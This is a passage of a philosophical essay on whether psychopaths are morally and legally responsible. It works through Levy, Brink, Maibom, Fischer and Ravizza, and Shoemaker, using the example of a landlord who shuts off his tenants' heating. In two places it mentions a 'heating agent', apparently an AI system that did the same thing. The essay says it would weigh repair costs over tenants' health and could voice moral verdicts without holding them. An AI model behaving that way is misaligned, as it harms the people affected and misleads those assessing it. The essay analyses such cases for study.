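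This argument does not concern motivation. Levy means "believe" in its most basic sense. From this he predicts that psychopaths will deny that some kinds of rule are binding on them, if researchers ask the right questions and the psychopaths have nothing to gain by giving the approved answer. An externalist can accept this too, since a person might believe that a rule binds him and still feel no pull to obey it.

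Levy also explains how someone could learn the pattern of moral talk without sharing the beliefs behind it. Many concepts apply to things because of other facts about them. A flat is warm because of its temperature, for example, and the council cannot make it warm by passing a resolution. Similarly, closing the valves is wrong partly because of what the cold does to the tenants, so official permission makes no difference if they suffer just as much. Anyone who sees that the wrongness depends on the suffering can work this out immediately. Someone who does not can only copy other people's usage, and may then have trouble with the authority question, as Dolan and Fullam's participants did.

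An obvious objection is that people often form beliefs by relying on what others say. Brink argues that psychopaths could likewise accept their community's word about which acts are wrong, even if they felt nothing for the victims. He compares them to a colour-blind driver who cannot tell red from green but knows that the red light is at the top. People would not excuse such a driver for running a red light. Brink also mentions people with Asperger's syndrome who have trouble reading social cues but learn explicitly what the cues mean and how to respond.

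These comparisons show that someone can lack empathy and still have moral beliefs, but not that the landlord has any. The driver takes the lamp's position as a sign of its colour, and so believes that the light is red. Similarly, the landlord would have to take people's condemnation as a sign that closing the valves really is wrong. He could just as easily take it as a fact about his neighbours, to bear in mind when dealing with them.

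There is little evidence about which of these things psychopaths do. Brink cites experiments in which they ranked the seriousness of offences, from cruel murders to theft and dishonesty, much as other people do, but someone who was merely good at predicting the usual ranking would have produced the same result. Glenn and her colleagues tested online volunteers, who had little reason to impress anyone. Those with more psychopathic traits said that harm mattered less to their moral judgements. That fits Levy's prediction, although giving harm less weight is very different from denying that one is bound to avoid it. But the students in Tassy's study gave much the same answers about what was acceptable whether they had many psychopathic traits or few. That counts a little against Levy, if we can learn anything about diagnosed psychopaths from students judging dilemmas.

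Levy's argument covers wrongness only insofar as it depends on causing distress, and he allows that psychopaths may grasp other parts of morality, such as some of the virtues. This makes little difference in the landlord's case, because almost everything wrong with closing the valves comes from what the cold does to the people in the flats.

### Whether knowing that an act is forbidden is enough

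Even if Levy is right that the landlord does not himself believe the act is wrong, the landlord still knows that people forbid it. Vargas and Nichols have suggested that this knowledge could be enough for responsibility, and so has Blair, whose experiment is the usual evidence for excusing psychopaths. Everyday cases give their view some support. A tourist who keeps his shoes on in a temple after the guide has asked everyone to remove them cannot defend himself by saying he saw no point in the rule.

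The tourist, however, can see that avoiding offence to his hosts is a reason to take his shoes off. Levy describes an argument that much of the force of ordinary conventions comes from moral reasons of this kind. Jumping a queue is wrong because the people in it reasonably expected others to wait their turn and planned accordingly. Someone who cannot see their frustration as a reason to wait misses most of the reason to obey the rule. On this argument, a psychopath deserves only as much blame as people deserve for breaking the most trivial conventions, perhaps those of fashion.

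That is a startling conclusion about a man who has put two people in hospital. It follows only if blame should depend on how the reasons look to the person who ignores them, and attributionists deny that it should.

Levy defended a simpler version of the argument in 2007, and Matravers's *Holding Psychopaths Responsible* sets it out in three steps. First, psychopaths think harming people is wrong only because the rules forbid it. Second, breaking a mere rule usually deserves much less blame than committing a moral wrong. Third, psychopaths therefore deserve less blame, arguably much less, than ordinary people who do the same harm.

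Levy had hoped to reach this conclusion without relying on metaethics, the study of what morality is and what it takes to grasp it. He saw no point in settling a disputed question by appealing to even more disputed principles. Matravers is sympathetic but doubts that metaethics can be avoided. Kantians tie morality to practical reasoning, so they will look for an intellectual incapacity in the psychopath. Humeans tie it to emotional responses, so they will ask whether he is capable of sympathy. Aristotelians think a proper grasp of morality takes both. Anyone who says that a particular deficit excuses the landlord therefore seems to be relying on one of these views.

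Matravers also doubts that the line between moral and conventional rules matters much in itself. Moral rules, he says, generally cover more serious wrongs, and malicious wounding is worse than an insult. If the seriousness of a wrong determines how much blame it deserves, the landlord does not deserve less blame just because he thinks of the rule as a convention, since he knows it protects people from grave harm.

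This objection is stronger against the 2007 argument than against the later one. Levy could reply that the landlord knows only that other people regard the harm as grave and doesn't believe it himself. By 2014 Levy had also given up the claim that the moral/conventional task tests for morality as such.

Heidi Maibom accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that culpability requires more than knowing the rules. Those who would excuse psychopaths often say that it requires "deep" moral understanding, which psychopaths lack because they have no empathy or because their practical reasoning is defective. Maibom argues that psychopaths are impaired in both abilities but have lost neither. She also thinks that people can understand morality deeply without empathy. Someone who believes that God prohibits an act understands the prohibition well enough to be responsible for breaking it. Autistic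 people often have trouble with empathy and can still be morally motivated. Almost every culture also permits harming some people, such as enemy soldiers, so a person needs more than a reaction to others' pain to know which harms are wrong.

Maibom's examples make it hard to maintain that a lack of empathy alone puts morality out of reach. They help less with the idealised landlord because, unlike the religious believer, he accepts no authority whose commands he takes to be binding on him. Her argument is more effective against the second premise's claim that nobody could expect him to know better. If real psychopaths have impaired but working abilities, some of them may be like the doctor who skipped the chart, ignorant of something they could have found out.

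Brink makes a similar argument about how hard it would be to find out. He quotes the psychologist Joseph Newman, who thinks most people automatically notice the consequences of their actions and their commitments to others, whereas psychopaths may notice them only with effort. Brink replies that something can be harder for one person than for others without being hard, and that even a hard task may leave a person a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Many people have to make an effort to behave decently, and we don't usually excuse them when they stop trying.

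### "Know" and "appreciate" in the insanity defence

Criminal law has its own version of the dispute, over whether the insanity defence should depend on "knowing" or "appreciating" that an act is wrong. Under the M'Naghten rules of 1843, the defence depends on what the defendant knew. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, excuses a defendant who lacked "substantial capacity" either to "appreciate" the wrongfulness of his conduct or to obey the law.

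A diagnosis of psychopathy is not enough for an insanity defence under either test. Jefferson and Sifferd (2018), in *Are Psychopaths Legally Insane?*, argue that people with the diagnosis vary so much in their abilities that it can at best give a court reason to order further assessment. Maibom agrees in her *Commentary on Jefferson & Sifferd, Are psychopaths legally insane?* (2018) that the defence must show how the illness affected the defendant's knowledge or his ability to avoid wrongdoing. The Code also excludes abnormalities that show themselves only in repeated crime or other antisocial behaviour, which is a further obstacle for psychopaths. Brink would drop that clause, arguing that a long enough record of such behaviour is itself evidence of incapacity.

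He explains the difference between the two verbs with an analogy. A person might recognise a fine wine without ever having tasted it, but to appreciate it he must have tasted it or have some idea of what makes it fine. Similarly, someone who appreciates that an act is wrong has at least a rudimentary grasp of why. The landlord clearly knows that closing the valves is wrong, in the thin sense that a wine merchant's clerk could know from the label which bottles are good, but he may not appreciate that it is wrong.

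Maibom therefore thinks that psychopaths are sane under the M'Naghten rules, but that there is a good case that they lack substantial capacity under the Code. She would still deny them the insanity defence. She considers psychopathy an essentially moral disorder, since by her count 15 of the 20 items on Hare's checklist describe moral problems, and she argues that excusing psychopaths would amount to excusing people for their crimes because they are bad. This argument seems hasty, because those who defend psychopaths want to excuse them for failing to understand something, and a bad person can also fail to understand.

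Statutes do not divide neatly by whether they use "know" or "appreciate." After a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity in 1982 of trying to assassinate President Reagan, Congress adopted a federal test that uses "appreciate" but does not excuse defendants for being unable to obey the law. Brink reads it as a version of M'Naghten. Jurisdictions also differ over whether "wrong" means morally or legally wrong. In Britain it means legally wrong, so a British landlord who knew he was committing a crime could not use this part of the defence. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argue that understanding legal wrongness requires moral understanding. Brink is not convinced, because a person with no moral understanding could still rank crimes by the length of their prison sentences.

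Coppola (2019), in *Motus Animi in Mente Insana*, criticises the law from the other direction. He argues that most insanity tests treat moral rationality as a matter of intellect and assess mainly the defendant's cognitive faculties. On this view, the landlord's ability to state the rule counts for a great deal, and his indifference to the tenants hardly matters.

Even if psychopaths do not appreciate that their acts are wrong, it is not obvious that responsibility requires them to. Brink thinks a responsible person must have a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which requires being able to recognise which acts are wrong and perhaps roughly how serious they are. Criminal law and basic morality do not call for much subtlety. Brink argues that the more appreciation adds to recognition, the harder it is to justify requiring it. This seems to be the best reply to the argument from ignorance.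 The landlord knew enough to leave the valves alone. If he still had no fair opportunity to do so, the more likely reason is that nothing he knew could motivate him.

Sinnott-Armstrong believes that appreciation does matter, but that statutes and courts have left the term vague. He proposes to define it in terms of implicit moral attitudes, the split-second reactions he tested in prisoners. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores reacted weakly to moral wrongs, so he concludes that psychopaths do not appreciate wrongfulness and therefore meet the legal criterion for insanity. He limits the claim to core prohibitions, such as those on murder and serious assault, because ordinary people's reactions to controversial questions vary.

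The proposal would give courts something to measure that a defendant cannot easily fake. But appreciating that an act is wrong probably does not consist in having these reactions. Sinnott-Armstrong models his approach on research into implicit bias, which found that many people who endorse racial equality have automatic reactions that conflict with it. Few of us would deny that such a person appreciates that discrimination is wrong, and no court should accept her reactions as an excuse for discriminating. Reactions can also fade. A detective who has investigated murders for thirty years may feel nothing when she reads the word "murder", but still explain better than most people what is wrong with killing. The lack of a reaction could be a useful warning sign, but a court would still have to find out what the defendant understood.

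### Telling a moral judgement from a forecast

Levy's prediction about what psychopaths would say suggests testing whether a person's answer to "What would people say about this act?" can differ from their answer to "Is it wrong?" A woman in a slaveholding town, to adapt an example of Levy's, may know that all her neighbours would condemn her for hiding a runaway and still think it right to hide him. A person who has only knowledge about morality could not give two different answers, because once he had worked out what people think, he would have nothing left to decide.

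An interviewer could test the landlord this way by keeping the harm the same and changing public opinion. After making sure he had nothing to gain from his answer, the interviewer would ask him to imagine that the whole country had come to approve of turning off old people's heating, though it made them just as ill as before. If he said that it would then be fine, he was probably reporting public opinion all along. An ordinary person might hesitate too, but she would want to know what everybody else had noticed that she had missed. If they had noticed nothing, she would have no reason to change her mind.

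If the landlord said that it would still be wrong, the interviewer would ask him why, and whether the rule applied to him. If he answered "Yes, and I broke it for the money", he would pass, because he accepts that the rule binds him. The test does not depend on whether the rule motivates him, so internalists and externalists can both use it.

Predicting moral opinion well does not count towards passing. A prediction is correct if it matches what people think, even if they are mistaken, so the best forecaster in the slaveholding town would say that hiding the runaway was wrong. Greater accuracy would only make the forecaster's answers match the neighbours' opinions more closely.

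A very good forecaster could also pass the interview by predicting how a person with moral convictions would answer. If told that the whole country approved of freezing old people, it would say that this was still wrong, because most people today would say so about such a country. The interviewer could not rule this out without knowing how the forecaster arrived at its answers. The heating agent has not taken even the spoken version of the test. It called the act seriously wrong and correctly predicted how people would judge it, but a system with no moral beliefs could have done both.

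## Whether being unable to respond to moral reasons excuses

A woman who cannot swim may know that she ought to save a drowning child. Nobody blames her for staying on the bank, because she could not have acted on what she knew. The landlord can open or close a valve as easily as anyone. But some philosophers think he lacks a different ability, that of seeing a tenant's health as a reason to leave a valve open and acting on that reason. They argue from two premises to a conclusion:

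1. It is fair to blame someone for a wrong only if he was able to recognise the moral reasons against it and act on them.
2. The landlord was unable to recognise the moral reasons against closing the valves, or unable to act on them.
3. So it is not fair to blame him for closing them.

### Why blame might be unfair

The first premise draws heavily on Wallace. Baxter (2017), in *Valuing Others*, explains that for Wallace, holding someone responsible means expecting him to meet a moral demand and being ready to resent him if he does not. Such expectations can be unfair. A teacher should not expect a pupil to follow instructions in a language he has never learned, let alone be angry when he doesn't. Wallace concludes that a responsible person needs the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control what he does in the light of them. He means general powers, like the skill a chess player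 still has in a game she throws away. The landlord could have them even if the state of his brain that morning made closing the valves inevitable. Wallace hopes this will avoid the dispute about whether anyone is free if every event has a prior cause.

Brink defends a similar view, which he developed with Dana Nelkin. They require a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, which consists of normative competence (the ability to recognise what is wrong and behave accordingly) and situational control (freedom from interference such as threats). Brink supports the view by pointing to strict liability, under which people answer for harm whether or not they were at fault. That may be acceptable for deciding who should pay for damage, but it seems unfair to blame or imprison anyone on that basis.

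For Wallace and Brink, responsibility depends on whether a person had these abilities, even if he did not use them. If it depended on using them, every wrongdoer would have an excuse, since doing wrong is a failure to use them. The ordinary greedy landlord therefore has no excuse. Neither does someone who brought the incapacity on himself, such as Brink's patient who, while well, chooses to stop taking the medication that keeps him competent, or Baxter's driver who cannot see a child in the road because he has blindfolded himself. Psychopaths did not bring their incapacity on themselves in this way, since they did not choose their genes or their childhoods.

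Attributionists reject the first premise because they think disregard for others is enough for blame, whatever its source. Philosophers who accept the premise still have to say how well a person must be able to respond to moral reasons to be blameworthy.

### How responsive a person must be

Fischer and Ravizza give the most detailed answer. They look at the process, or "mechanism," that led to an act, such as ordinary deliberation or a hypnotist's command. For the person to be responsible, the mechanism must be their own and must respond to reasons. To test whether it responds, Fischer and Ravizza hold it fixed and imagine it operating in situations where the reasons are different. If a drug made the landlord tender-hearted for an afternoon, he might leave the valves open, but that would not show whether the mechanism that led him to close them responds to reasons.

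*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, which tests the theory against research on autism, sets out three grades of responsiveness:

- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and does otherwise.
- It is weakly responsive if this happens in at least one possible scenario.
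- It is moderately responsive if the person recognises reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible scenario.

Fischer and Ravizza require moderate responsiveness to reasons for moral responsibility. Requiring strong responsiveness would excuse a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but gives in to a temptation he could have resisted. If weak responsiveness were enough, we would have to blame a shoplifter who could have stopped himself only if a teenager in the café next door had been reading *Ham on Rye*, even though one bizarre exception does not show that he was in control.

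To check for the right pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer asking a person what he would treat as a sufficient reason in various real and hypothetical situations. The interviewer must be able to make sense of his answers, given his preferences, values and beliefs, and the answers must be at least minimally grounded in reality. A man who turned off the radiators because he thought they were poisoning everyone might give answers that make sense given his beliefs, but they would not be grounded in reality.

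The landlord does well for most of this interview. Suppose closing the valves saves him £300. He says he would close them if the fine were £200, but not if it were £400 or £4,000, so he understands that if a weaker reason is enough to stop him, a stronger one is too. But he would close them whether the tenants only shivered or ended up in hospital. He would close them even if twelve people died, provided nobody could trace the deaths to him. The heating agent would give similar answers, with the cost of burst pipes in place of the fine.

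The interviewer may find these answers chilling, but she can follow them easily because she has to take the landlord's own values into account. Fischer and Ravizza therefore need their further condition that the pattern include some moral reasons, since without it a consistently callous person would pass the test as easily as a decent one.

Whether the landlord meets this condition depends on what it takes to recognise a moral reason. If asked whether a tenant's pneumonia is a reason to leave the heat on, he might say that it is for most people. If that answer counts as recognising the reason, he is receptive to it, and not much more is needed to make him culpable. Fischer and Ravizza hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. On their view, since the landlord would react to a fine, he can also react to the pneumonia.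 If his answer does not count as recognising the reason, he is not responsible, even if he reacts to fines.

This test of reactivity is very generous. Brink takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele the example of an agoraphobe who would not leave his house for his daughter's wedding but would leave if the house were on fire. That he would leave in a fire does not seem to show that he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire would set off a different mechanism, but they would then need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another. Brink instead requires that a competent person regularly recognise sufficient reasons and regularly act on them.

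Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, argues that psychopaths are a counterexample to the assumption about reactivity. He thinks at least two systems underlie receptivity to reasons, and reactivity divides in a similar way. If so, the landlord's response to a fine may be little evidence of whether he could respond to a tenant's suffering, much as hearing low notes does not show that someone can hear high ones. Ramirez adds that Fischer and Ravizza's earlier replies to such worries rely on a form of internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if he is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Fischer and Ravizza wanted their theory to be neutral about internalism.

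### Failing to feel and failing to understand

Shoemaker argued in 2011 that psychopaths have an emotional deficit that makes them insensitive to certain kinds of moral reason, and that they therefore lack certain kinds of moral responsibility. In his abstract, Finlay describes this conclusion as a lack of criminal responsibility, but he makes clear in the article that Shoemaker thinks psychopaths may still be criminally responsible. On Shoemaker's account, the landlord can work out that a tenant is cold and frightened, but he does not share her distress.

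Finlay replies that "insensitive" could mean two things. Someone with a cognitive insensitivity is unaware of moral reasons. The landlord might not realise that the tenant is frightened, or might realise it but not see that her fear gives him a reason to do anything. Someone with a conative insensitivity is aware of the reasons but not moved by them. Finlay argues that either meaning creates a problem for Shoemaker.

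Cognitive insensitivity is a plausible excuse, because nobody can act on a reason he cannot notice. But a failure to share other people's feelings does not seem enough to cause it. If the landlord understands that his tenant is frightened, and that other people would leave the heat on for that reason, it is hard to see what he has failed to notice. Shoemaker would have to say that psychopaths also fail to understand emotions, a larger deficit than the one he attributed to them.

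Conative insensitivity, or being unmoved by a reason, is much easier to explain by a lack of feeling. But being unmoved by a reason seems too easy an excuse. Finlay's main objection is that conative insensitivity would not explain why psychopaths make mistakes in moral judgement and often appeal to the rules instead of the harm.

The evidence for those mistakes comes from Blair's 1995 study, which Finlay accepted for the sake of argument. That evidence has looked weaker since Aharoni and his colleagues published their study of prisoners, a year after Finlay's article. Shoemaker could therefore say that psychopaths are aware of moral reasons but unmoved by them, without contradicting much of the evidence. Zamir Bulbul takes this position in his thesis (2025). He argues that psychopaths reason fairly normally about morality, but that being unmoved by moral reasons makes them unfit targets for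 resentment, though not for hatred, disgust or fear. He still has to explain why being unmoved should excuse anyone.

Finlay considers one way Shoemaker might avoid the dilemma. On an expressivist view, to recognise something as a reason is at least partly to give it weight when deciding what to do. The landlord gives his tenants' pneumonia no weight, so he does not recognise it as a reason, however much he knows about it. A lack of feeling could then explain what looks like a lack of awareness.

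Finlay asks whose point of view psychopaths take when they make moral judgements. If they were reporting what they treat as reasons, they would presumably see little wrong with hurting people, but their answers mostly resemble everyone else's. He concludes that their judgements are deferential, meaning they describe or imitate the moral outlook of ordinary people. But psychopaths who understood other people's feelings and deferred to their views should have given almost entirely normal answers, and Finlay believed they did not.

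This reply also depends on the disputed mistakes. Even so, the expressivist view does not help Shoemaker much. An ordinary greedy landlord may also give his tenants' health no weight when he closes the valves, and he has no excuse, even if we call his indifference a failure to recognise a reason. Shoemaker needs to show that a psychopath cannot give the reason any weight.

In correspondence with Finlay, Shoemaker endorsed a different answer. Someone blind from birth can know that the sky is blue without knowing what blue looks like, and psychopaths may know about other people's emotions in a similar way. Finlay allows that this might prevent them from seeing reasons based on those emotions, but he points out that it would be a real deficit in understanding. He thinks psychopaths probably have such a deficit, since they do badly on some tests of recognising emotions. It seems to give the landlord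 a better excuse for terrifying his tenants than for freezing them, because he may never have felt much fear but has been cold and ill himself.

### Reasons that apply only to other people

Baxter thinks the landlord could understand all this and still have an excuse. He distinguishes being oblivious to a reason from being impervious to it. A host who offers wine to a recovering alcoholic without knowing about the addiction is oblivious to the reason not to. A psychopath is impervious to it if he knows about the addiction, and knows that other people would consider it a compelling reason, but doesn't see it as a reason for *him*.

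According to Baxter, psychopaths cannot respond to moral reasons because they cannot value other people except as a means to something they want. He takes an example from the psychologist Martha Stout, in which a man named Luke married a woman for her house and salary, then pretended to be depressed so that nobody would ask why he spent his days by the pool. He had been very attentive to her at first, when he needed to be. Similarly, a landlord might keep a tenant's home heated only because her nephew worked for the tax office.

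This incapacity would not excuse everything the landlord did. Baxter holds that a person can be responsible for an act under one description but not another. He imagines a careless chef whose undercooked shellfish makes a terrorist too ill to hijack a plane the next day. The chef is responsible for poisoning a customer, but not for saving the passengers, because he could not have known about them. Similarly, if the cold burst the pipes after the landlord closed the valves, he could be responsible for making a bad business decision but not for injuring his tenants.

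Baxter thinks moral reasons apply to psychopaths but not to wild animals, so a psychopath who injures someone does wrong, even if he cannot respond to those reasons, while a wild animal does not. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that a psychopath has some reason not to cause intense pain, even if the psychopath denies it.

To show that imperviousness excuses, Baxter describes two time-travellers. One is a woman from our time who visits a future society that regards eating animals with horror, where she secretly eats the chicken sandwiches she has brought. The other is a man from an ancient culture that enslaved people of a certain ethnicity, who arrives in our time and treats people of that ethnicity appallingly. Both travellers know what the people around them think, but neither sees why it should matter. Baxter concludes that neither is morally responsible for committing the wrong that the locals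 see in their actions.

The woman with the sandwiches may seem innocent partly because many readers eat chicken themselves. The other traveller is harder to excuse, especially once he has lived among us for a while and talked to the people he mistreats. Baxter anticipates this objection and accepts that both travellers might come to see the moral reasons in time. A psychopath therefore has a lasting excuse only if he is unable to see them.

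Baxter thinks children learn to value others through emotion and empathy, and that people who lack enough of either, through no fault of their own, never develop the ability. He applies this only to "hardcore" psychopaths, whose deficits are the most severe.

Baxter takes much of his evidence for psychopaths' outlook from case histories like Luke's. Cleckley's patients repeatedly squandered money their families had lent them, and Baxter infers that they were impervious to obligations, though he knows of no quantitative evidence for this. The cases are good evidence that these men did not care what they owed to anyone, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have cared.

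### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

Brink accepts that it is hard to distinguish people who can't respond to moral reasons from people who won't, but he does not think it impossible. We face the same problem with knowledge, since we also have to distinguish people who cannot see that an act is wrong from people who have not bothered to think about it. Brink suggests looking at how someone behaves over a long period, and at physiological tests such as whether their skin responds to other people's distress.

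The legal scholar Stephen Morse proposes a quicker test. He argues that an addict can resist a craving because he would resist it if someone held a gun to his head. Kant made a similar argument about a man who claims his lust is irresistible but would control it if a gallows stood outside the house. Brink replies that people may be able to resist only under an extreme threat, and he gives the agoraphobe as an example.

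Threats are an especially poor test in the landlord's case, because nobody doubts that he responds to them. A better test would change what happens to the tenants while leaving his own prospects the same. Would he leave the heat on if it cost him only a penny, if a tenant came to his door in tears, or if twelve people were going to die? An ordinary greedy man would leave it on at some point. If the landlord never did, in a wide range of such cases, that would be about the best behavioural evidence we could get that he is unable to respond to moral reasons.

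Brink does not think anyone has shown that psychopaths are unable to act on moral norms. They fail to do so more often than other people, but so do weak-willed people, who are still responsible. To establish an inability, one would have to show that psychopaths follow moral norms only in exceptional cases. Brink observes that they often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching.

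This observation is weak evidence on its own, because people who are being watched have selfish reasons to behave well. The landlord's good behaviour in front of a housing inspector would show that he can follow the rule, but not that he could follow it for the sake of a tenant's health. His behaviour when nobody is checking would be more informative.

The landlord's incapacity is also harder to establish than the agoraphobe's. The agoraphobe may badly want to go to the wedding and fail when he tries, but the landlord does not try to care about his tenants, so there is no failed attempt to show that he can't. A defender could reply that a person must already care a little before he will try to care more, so someone with a total incapacity would never try. That seems right about the idealised psychopath. But Radecki's high-scoring prisoners did not, as a group, report a total lack of sympathy,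 and many of them may have had enough sympathy to start trying.

### Partial incapacity

If these abilities come in degrees, responsibility may do so too. Brink expresses this in a formula. The blame or punishment a person deserves, *P*, is proportional to his desert, *D*, which is the product of how wrong the act was, *W*, and how responsible he was for it, *R*:

$$P \propto D = W \times R$$

Blame should be proportional to responsibility, so a partial incapacity should reduce blame without removing it. If two landlords do the same wrong but one is only half as responsible, he deserves half as much blame, though nobody can measure responsibility so precisely. Glenn, Focquaert and Raine (2015) similarly argue in *Psychopathy and Free Will From a Philosophical and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspective* that offenders with severe psychopathy should not be criminally responsible, and that those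 with mild psychopathy should be only partly responsible.

A court that must choose between full responsibility and none needs a threshold. Brink would require substantial capacity for responsibility, because many people think it worse to punish someone too much than too little. Judges could still take smaller impairments into account in sentencing.

Those who think blame requires capacity can avoid the seemingly perverse conclusion that a man deserves less blame for being more callous. They can distinguish how much he cares from how much he is able to care. On this view, if two landlords are equally indifferent to their tenants, the one who could more easily have cared is more to blame. By this standard, Brink finds no strong case at present for excusing psychopaths. He sees little evidence that they cannot recognise wrongdoing, so he thinks a better case would have to come from research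 on their ability to control what they do.

### Whether fear of punishment is enough

Shoemaker thinks psychopaths can be criminally responsible without being morally responsible, because they can see that obeying the law is in their interest. Finlay is less sure, because psychopaths tend to be imprudent as well as callous. He suggests that caring about other people and about one's own future may both depend on vividly imagining how someone would feel in circumstances that are not present. For example, a landlord who cannot imagine how his tenants would feel in hospital may also find it hard to imagine how he would feel if he were later taken to court.

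Brink agrees that psychopaths feel less fear than other people, but he does not think this stops them from knowing that they risk punishment. They clearly dislike prison and want to get out.

Finlay tentatively reverses Shoemaker's view, suggesting that psychopaths might be morally but not criminally responsible. If they inevitably commit crimes, and could not have avoided being psychopaths, then they never had the power to avoid crime altogether. It may be unjust to punish people for what they could not avoid, but Finlay thinks judging their characters harshly is not unjust in the same way. He concedes that courts punish particular crimes, and that someone who was bound to commit some crime might still have been able to avoid the one being punished. His evidence that psychopaths inevitably commit crimes is also thin, since it rests largely on the psychologist Kent Kiehl's opinion that psychopaths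 outside prison have not been caught yet.

The landlord in our example can respond to a large enough fine. If fairness requires only that he could have avoided doing wrong, such a fine would give him a fair opportunity, because he would leave the valves open and keep the tenants warm. Fischer and Ravizza would still not consider him morally responsible unless he could recognise some moral reasons.

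Gary Watson's account of blame helps to explain why they might be right. He regards blame as a way of addressing moral demands to people, and thinks psychopaths are "unreachable by the language of moral address". When the tenant's daughter resents the landlord, she is demanding some regard for her mother, and he would not have shown it if he had kept her mother warm only to avoid a fine. If only the fine could have moved him, it may be fair to fine him but unfair to resent him. If no law had protected his tenants, he would have had no reason he could act on to leave the valves open.

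## Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

A tenant's daughter may accept that it would be unfair to resent the landlord and still despise him, and Shoemaker thinks she could be right to do both. In his book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), he tries to explain the mixed feelings people have about "marginal" agents, such as people with psychopathy, autism, dementia and depression. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), he gives the example of people with fairly advanced Alzheimer's, who may be unable to make good decisions about their futures but can still be kind. Earlier theories tended to count marginal agents as either fully responsible or, more often, not responsible at all.

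Strawson's theory has trouble with these cases because it treats quality of will as a single thing. Watson pointed out that a psychotic person can be hostile and a sociopath indifferent, so both seem to show ill will even if it would be wrong to resent them. Strawson's readers disagree about whether "will" means a person's character, judgement or regard for others. Shoemaker argues that it means all three, and that people respond to each with different emotions.

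### Character, judgement and regard

Admiration and disdain are responses to character. Someone who admires a generous landlord wants to be more like him. Shoemaker thinks a person's character consists of what he cares about emotionally and the values he is committed to. A miser, for example, might love money and believe that everyone should look after himself. Talbert explains in his 2016 review of *Responsibility from the Margins* that attributability requires a character of this kind but not an ability to recognise moral reasons. Animals and very young children may lack such a character.

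Regret and pride are responses to judgement. Regret is the painful feeling of having decided badly, and it makes people want to change how they decide. The corresponding response to someone else's bad decision is disapproval. A person is answerable for a decision if others can sensibly ask why he made it instead of a different one. Shoemaker argues that this question makes sense only if the person could see some reason to decide otherwise. Someone who could see no reason to leave the valves open did not weigh that option against closing them, so he has no comparison to defend.

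Anger and gratitude are responses to how much regard someone shows, meaning whether they take other people seriously enough. When you are angry at someone, you see them as having slighted you and want to confront them about it. A slight need not be a moral wrong or reflect a person's character, since a considerate person can treat somebody dismissively on a whim. But Shoemaker thinks regard for others depends on empathy, so only someone capable of empathy can be accountable and therefore a fitting target of anger.

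### How the three kinds come apart

In the book, Shoemaker reached different verdicts on three conditions:

| | Attributability (admiration, disdain) | Answerability (pride, regret) | Accountability (gratitude, anger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Yes | In an attenuated sense | No |
| High-functioning autism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mild intellectual disability | Yes | No | Yes |

It is therefore fitting to disdain a psychopath for his cruelty but not to be angry with him. His answerability is less clear. In the précis, Shoemaker calls psychopaths answerable without qualification, because they can make certain evaluative judgements. Talbert reports that in *Responsibility from the Margins* they are answerable only in an attenuated sense, and Abelson's review of the book describes them as answerable "to some degree".

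The landlord's case suggests how these descriptions could fit together. He can explain why he thought the saving on gas was worth the risk of a fine, and he could regret the decision if he was wrong. He cannot explain why he put the saving before his tenants' health, because he never saw their health as a reason to leave the heat on. So he would be answerable for misjudging the risk but not for ignoring the tenants.

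An autistic caretaker might also leave tenants in the cold, but because he had not noticed that they were miserable. Shoemaker notes that some autistic people make good decisions once they have all the facts but find some facts hard to recognise, especially when this involves reading other people. If a tenant told the caretaker she was miserable, he could take it into account, and he would be answerable for what he then decided. Shoemaker nonetheless thought in 2015 that impaired empathy made anger at such people unfitting.

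Shoemaker describes many adults with mild intellectual disabilities as having the opposite profile. A caretaker with such a disability might close the valves because she could not work out how cold the flats would get. It may be inappropriate to criticise her judgement, but a tenant could still ask her to "feel what she has done". He thinks she could do this, because it requires empathy rather than skill in weighing reasons.

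Talbert finds it odd that, on Shoemaker's theory, disdain for a psychopath's cruelty is fitting but disapproval of his judgement is not. When people call someone cruel, they usually disapprove of him, partly because of the judgements he is disposed to make. Talbert suspects that Shoemaker would not object to the word "disapprove", as long as people did not mean the response that suits someone who could have judged better. In a later paper, *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Talbert argues that Shoemaker has not given strong enough reasons for requiring these abilities. If Talbert is right, it may be impossible to separate the three kinds of responsibility as Shoemaker hopes.

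Shoemaker has since changed his mind about autism. In *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (2022), he worries that people who exempt someone from accountability also tend to withdraw from him emotionally. He now considers autistic people accountable, though sometimes in non-standard ways, because they have values of their own that guide what they do, such as calm and respect for personal space. He still exempts extreme psychopaths. He argues that they lack empathy even for themselves and cannot really care about anything, so their cruelty seems to express their disorder and not their identity.

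This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier verdict that psychopaths are fitting targets of disdain. Disdain is a response to character, which depends partly on what a person cares about, so someone who cared about nothing would have little character to disdain. The explanation also does not fit the landlord, who cares about money and pursues it sensibly. Shoemaker could reply that a love of money is too shallow to make anyone accountable. But the book gives a better reason for exempting the landlord, which is that he is incapable of regard for others.

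### The loud party

To explain what this incapacity involves, Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, describes a party where the music is so loud that the neighbour can't sleep. The host ought to turn it down but doesn't, and Shoemaker considers three explanations. The host may dislike his neighbour and be happy to keep her awake. He may know he is keeping her awake but enjoy the music so much that her sleep starts to seem unimportant. Or he may be so absorbed in the party that her sleep never enters his mind.

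In all three cases the host disregards his neighbour, but Shoemaker thinks he judges badly only in the first two. The spiteful host treats the fact that his neighbour will lie awake as a reason to leave the music on. The selfish host sees it as a reason to turn the music down but gives it too little weight. The absorbed host does not see it as a reason at all. Shoemaker says he lacks "reasonish regard". Someone with this regard sees other people's interests as at least possible reasons, before deciding how good those reasons are.

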